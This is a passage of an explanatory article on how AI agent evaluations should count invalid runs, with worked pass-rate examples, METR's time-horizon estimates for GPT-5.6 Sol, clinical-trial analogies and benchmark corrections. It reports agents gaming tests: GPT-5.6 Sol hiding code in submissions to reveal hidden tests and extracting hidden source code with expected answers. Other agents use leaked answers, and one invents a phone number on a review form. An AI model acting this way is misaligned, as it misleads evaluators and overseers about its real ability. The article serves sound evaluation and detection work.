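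Crashes can have the same effect because they are more common on long tasks. If a run has a 2% chance of crashing in each hour, a one-hour run finishes 98% of the time and a 20-hour run only 67% of the time. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so deleting the crashed runs leaves an easier set of tasks than the agent attempted.

### Four pass rates from the same 200 runs

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs. Of these, 70 are valid passes and 80 are valid failures. In another 40, the agent passed by using a leaked answer, and in the last 10 it failed because the environment was broken. The evaluator can report four different results:

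| Treatment of the 50 invalid runs | Pass rate | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grader's verdicts | 110/200 = 55% | How often did the grader record a pass? |
| Drop them | 70/150 = 46.7% | How often did the agent pass when nothing went wrong? |
| Count them as failures | 70/200 = 35% | How many of the runs ended in a valid pass? |
| Assume nothing about them | 70/200 to 120/200 = 35% to 60% | What could the pass rate have been without the faults? |

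The top of the range is higher than the original score of 55% because the agent might also have passed the 10 runs in which the environment was broken.

Most evaluators want to know how the agent would have done in a sound setup. If it would have passed a share $q_L$ of the leaked runs and a share $q_B$ of the broken ones without the faults, the answer is

$$\frac{70+40\,q_L+10\,q_B}{200}.$$

Dropping the invalid runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed 46.7% of them, as it did the valid runs. That may be about right for the broken runs, but it is a guess for the leaked ones. If the agent looked up answers only when it was stuck, $q_L$ might be 10%, and the pass rate would be about 39%. In Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns, agents answered eight of 11 questions correctly again after the leak was closed. Using that rate for $q_L$ gives a pass rate of about 52%.

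The evaluator can remove part of the bias by comparing runs on similar tasks. Suppose half of the 200 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| | Valid passes | Valid failures | Leaked answer | Broken environment | Pass rate of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs on easy tasks | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 66.7% |
| 100 runs on hard tasks | 10 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 16.7% |

After the deletion, 90 of the 150 remaining runs are on easy tasks. If the evaluator gives easy and hard tasks equal weight again, the pass rate falls from 46.7% to 41.7%. This is probably still too high, because the deleted runs, in which the agent looked up answers, may have been on the hardest of the hard tasks. The method can't be used for a task on which every run is invalid, because there are no runs left to weight.

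The range from 35% to 60% doesn't account for chance. With 200 independent runs, each end is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, so a cautious evaluator would report something like 28% to 67%. That range is wide, but it describes what evaluators can establish from the runs without further assumptions.

### When to drop, rerun or count as a failure

Dropping runs is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to how the agent would have performed. For example, if the runs were in random order and a provider had an outage one morning, the remaining runs are still a fair sample, though a smaller one.

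Evaluators can also reasonably drop a faulty task for every model, provided they limit their claim to the remaining tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues removed half of the τ-bench airline tasks, they reported the score before and after. They also published a table of all 50 tasks, with the fault they found in each and whether three other reviews had flagged it, so a reader who disagrees about a task can put it back.

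Rerunning invalid runs is usually better than dropping them if the evaluator can repair the fault and the same model version is still available. Suppose the evaluator reruns all 50 invalid runs once, and the agent passes 18, fails 30 and finds another leak in two. The pass rate is then between 44% and 45%, depending on the last two runs, so the range has narrowed from 25 percentage points to one. The original runs are still evidence of how the agent behaved, so if the evaluator also wants to report how often it uses leaked answers, that rate should be based on all 200 of them.

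Counting an invalid run as a failure makes sense when following the rules is part of the claim. A client who would reject copied work may want to know how often the agent delivers its own work, and for that question the 40 leaked runs are failures. It makes less sense for the 10 broken runs, in which the agent may have done nothing wrong. An evaluator could count the leaked runs as failures and drop the broken ones, which gives 70/190, or 36.8%.

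The 55% as scored is a poor measure of the agent's ability, but it is still worth reporting because many published scores are calculated that way. In their study of cheating, Kouremetis and colleagues reported the pass rate both with and without the passes that showed signs of cheating.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule mattered far more in a real case from June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length here means how long a person would take, and an agent may finish much faster.

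GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

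| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row ends at 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work for a person.

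Discarding the cheating runs was so damaging because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The suite already had few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, METR counts 31 that take a human eight hours or more, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours, so horizons of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations far beyond any task the model attempted.

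The extrapolation comes from a curve. METR models an agent's chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (METR writes the formula with logarithms, but it is the same curve.)

The time horizon $h$ can be sensitive to how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, half its runs are valid passes and another quarter are passes by cheating. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, the agent's pass rate on the 16-hour tasks is 50% and its time horizon is 16 hours. If the evaluator counts them as passes, the pass rate is 75%, so the odds of success fall only from 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks to 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. On this curve, the odds fall by the same factor each time the task becomes 16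 times longer, so they reach 1 to 1 at 256 hours, 16 times the first estimate.

The true value may lie outside the range of 11.3 to 270 hours, unlike in the invented example, where 35% and 60% were the lower and upper limits. Turning a failure into a success can only raise a pass rate, but it can lower an estimate taken from a fitted curve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was much steeper without the failures on easy tasks. To find the extremes of such an estimate, the evaluator has to refit the curve under many assumptions about the invalid runs.

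The 11.3-hour estimate is the one to compare with METR's earlier measurements, since METR calculated those in the same way. It probably understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. The 71-hour estimate may be too high. If the model cheated mostly where it was stuck, discarding those runs removed likely failures on the tasks that determine the horizon.

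METR still had to assess risk, so it used other evidence. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so those scores were not independent evidence.

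Publishing all three figures was much better than publishing only the standard one. The post would have been more useful if it had also given the number of runs in which the model cheated and the lengths of those tasks. METR warns that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap between the figures partly reflects the setup.

### What clinical trials do

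Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or drop out of a study. Their reporting guideline, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), dates from 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists the minimum that a report of a randomised trial should contain.

The guideline includes the *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram*, a chart with boxes for the number of people assessed, excluded, randomised, given the intended treatment, lost during follow-up and included in the final analysis. Researchers have to give reasons for the losses in each group. A reader can see if the treatment group lost 30 people and the comparison group lost only five.

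Trials also distinguish between the treatment people were assigned and the treatment they received. Suppose a drug has such bad side effects that the sickest patients stop taking it. If researchers analyse only the patients who kept to the plan, the treated group will look healthier than it should, because the comparison group has kept its sickest patients. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to take. Departures from the plan still belong in the report, and the *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* includes an item on how the treatment was actually given, including whether participants adhered to it.

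In an agent evaluation that randomly adds a cue to half the runs, some agents will never open the file that contains it. Dropping those runs would be the same mistake as dropping patients who stopped taking the drug in a clinical trial, because the agents that open the file may differ from those that don't. All the runs should stay in the group they were assigned to.

The comparison works less well for a leaked answer. Researchers can still record whether a patient who stopped taking the drug recovered, but when an agent copies a solution, nobody observes whether it could have solved the task without it. An evaluator who keeps all 110 passes in the earlier example as "intention to treat" includes 40 that don't measure this ability. The leaked runs are more like patients whose blood samples the laboratory mixed up. Their outcomes are missing, so the evaluator needs to report a range for the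 pass rate or rerun the tasks.

Many capability tests also have no comparison group. Intention-to-treat analysis protects comparisons between randomly assigned groups, but it gives no special protection to a single pass rate. When an evaluation compares two models on the same tasks, the tendency to cheat is not randomly assigned, and one model may produce many more invalid runs than the other.

Evaluators can restore the environment and start the same model again from the beginning, which doctors can't do with a patient who has already taken a drug. This is a big advantage, but it also makes it easy to repeat runs until the result looks right, so a flow chart for agents needs a line for reruns, which the clinical version doesn't have.

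### What the report should contain

The table below is a template, filled in with the 200-run example for Model A and invented figures for a second model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 200 | 200 |
| Runs completed | 194 | 197 |
| Valid passes | 70 | 88 |
| Valid failures | 80 | 102 |
| Invalid: passed with a leaked answer | 40 | 4 |
| Invalid: failed in a broken environment | 10 | 6 |
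| Uncertain | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate as scored | 55% | 46% |
| Pass rate with invalid runs dropped | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Pass rate with invalid runs as failures | 35% | 44% |
| Range if nothing is assumed | 35% to 60% | 44% to 49% |
| Reruns: passed, failed, invalid again | 18, 30, 2 | 4, 6, 0 |
| Pass rate with reruns substituted | 44% to 45% | 46% |
| Transcripts | Public for 20 tasks, on request for the rest | Same |

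Model A is ahead of Model B in the original scores, level with it when the invalid runs are dropped, and behind it when they count as failures. A report that gave only one of these rows could have supported any of the three rankings, depending on the row. After the reruns, the models differ by a point or two, which could easily be chance with 200 runs each.

The report should identify one main estimate, which the evaluator should have chosen before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator and anyone who quotes the report can pick whichever estimate they prefer. If some runs remain uncertain, the range should account for them as well as the invalid ones. The reason codes from the review can also go in the table, or in an appendix if there are many.

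A report that covers conduct as well as capability should list failed attempts to cheat separately. These attempts don't inflate the pass rate, so they would otherwise be counted with the ordinary failures.

Most benchmarks fall well short of this. Zhu and colleagues found that the developers of eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation. When a full review is impractical, they suggest estimating a flaw's effect from a sample. If Model A's evaluator could read only 40 of the model's 110 passes, chosen at random, and found leaked answers in 14, the total among all 110 would probably be between about 25 and 50. Even with that range, readers would know not to trust the 55%.

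Human help and money also need an entry. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs, and their App Store experiment shows why the total isn't enough. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on development. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Someone who saw only the total would overestimate the cost of building a simple app by a factor of 40. The transcript also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody could have learned from the app's publication alone.

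Reports should also make clear which runs belong to the official evaluation. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical questions, and its page about them separates official benchmark runs from solutions found in other ways. In an official run, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. For solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts, the page gives the model and date and links to the proof and transcript where these have been published. Without the separation, a model with 50 unofficial attempts at a problem could look better than one with a single official attempt.

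### Correcting a published figure

Evaluators often discover a fault after publication, when other people have already quoted the score. A correction should give the cause, the date, and the old and new values. The original should stay available so that readers can tell which version an older article used.

METR's statistical mistake of March 2026 is a fairly good example. The software that fitted the success curves was meant to find the curve that best matched the results, but it also contained a penalty for steep slopes. In simplified form, it maximised

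$$C \times (\text{fit to the results}) - \beta^2,$$

with $C$ set to 10. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model whose horizon lies near the end of the task suite, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models, it tended to come out too short. METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

METR's results page lists the repair in a one-line update dated 3 March, which doesn't give the size of the change. On 20 March, METR published a longer explanation that compares the old and new values for all models. It also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data and found that several would lower the recent horizons further. METR's data and analysis code are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The results page still shows the results from the earlier task suite next to the current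 ones.

One of these alternative analyses shows that an estimate can depend heavily on which tasks are included, even without any cheating. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by less than 10% for most models, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well, and METR thinks those results were legitimate. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. METR also published the results for individual tasks, which was useful because a reader who saw only the drop might have suspected a leak.

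Epoch AI had to correct the FrontierMath benchmark itself, a set of very difficult mathematics problems divided into Tiers 1–3 and the harder Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked the flags. Readers therefore knew to treat the existing scores with caution about a month before the corrected version appeared.

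The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The increase from a third to 42% shows that the first round of flags was not mostly false alarms. The AI-assisted review was still under way in May, so the two figures don't measure how many errors that review missed. Epoch AI has kept the original version available.

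Scores on the old version of FrontierMath can't be compared with scores on v2, because some problems now have different answers and 12 have been removed. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, the corrected scores were higher but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI rescored a selection of notable models. Otherwise, a newer model could have seemed to make a large advance only because nobody had tested the older ones on the corrected problems.

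When a correction affects only some models, the evaluator should check whether it changes any conclusion people drew from the original results. Anthropic's correction of a Humanity's Last Exam score from 53.1% to 53.0% probably doesn't. A 20% reduction in a time horizon could matter if someone had used the figure to decide whether a model crossed a risk threshold. In that case, the evaluator should directly tell the people who made the decision.

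### The costs of publishing more

Transcripts are the best evidence that the evaluator labelled the runs correctly, but they also contain the tasks and often the answers. If they appear online, later agents can find them and later models may be trained on them. METR keeps most of its tasks private and tests open models only through providers that don't store the data, and publishing every transcript would make those precautions pointless.

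Releasing the logs for only some problems can avoid most of this. Epoch AI has made 12 FrontierMath problems public and lets readers inspect the full logs for them, while its reported scores come from the private problems. Readers can see how the evaluation works without learning the answers to the private ones. However, they can't check whether a run on a private problem was labeled correctly, and the public problems may not include the ones where something went wrong.

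Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They argue that developers who publish a score should normally be expected to release the logs, with suitable access controls, and note that the leaderboards for SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release theirs. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults, which are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media. The register would have to describe leaks without showing agents where to find them.

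If an evaluator redacts a transcript by deleting the whole passage in which an agent reads the answer, outside readers cannot confirm that the run was invalid. Replacing only the answer with a label, such as "expected value for task 12", is better because readers can still follow what the agent did. The same method works for personal details in evaluations built from real conversations, although a person may still be identifiable from the rest of the text.

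Hacking tests need more caution because their transcripts can contain working attacks and the names of organisations that haven't yet fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit. The evaluator can publish the number of affected runs straight away and release the details later, or share them only with the organisations concerned and a trusted reviewer.

Developers may also restrict what an outside evaluator can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the post only for confidential information, and that the review didn't change any conclusions. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation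 as formal oversight. Before starting work, an evaluator who accepts such terms should try to secure the right to publish the counts of invalid runs. It should disclose the terms whether or not it gets that right.

The report's length is the easiest problem to manage. Transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and few readers will want more than a page. The report can open with the summary table and come with a data file that lists each run's model, task number, original verdict, final label and reason code. Anyone could use that file to recalculate a pass rate under a different rule, and it would reveal almost nothing about the tasks. If the file also included each task's length, readers of a report like METR's could refit the curve.
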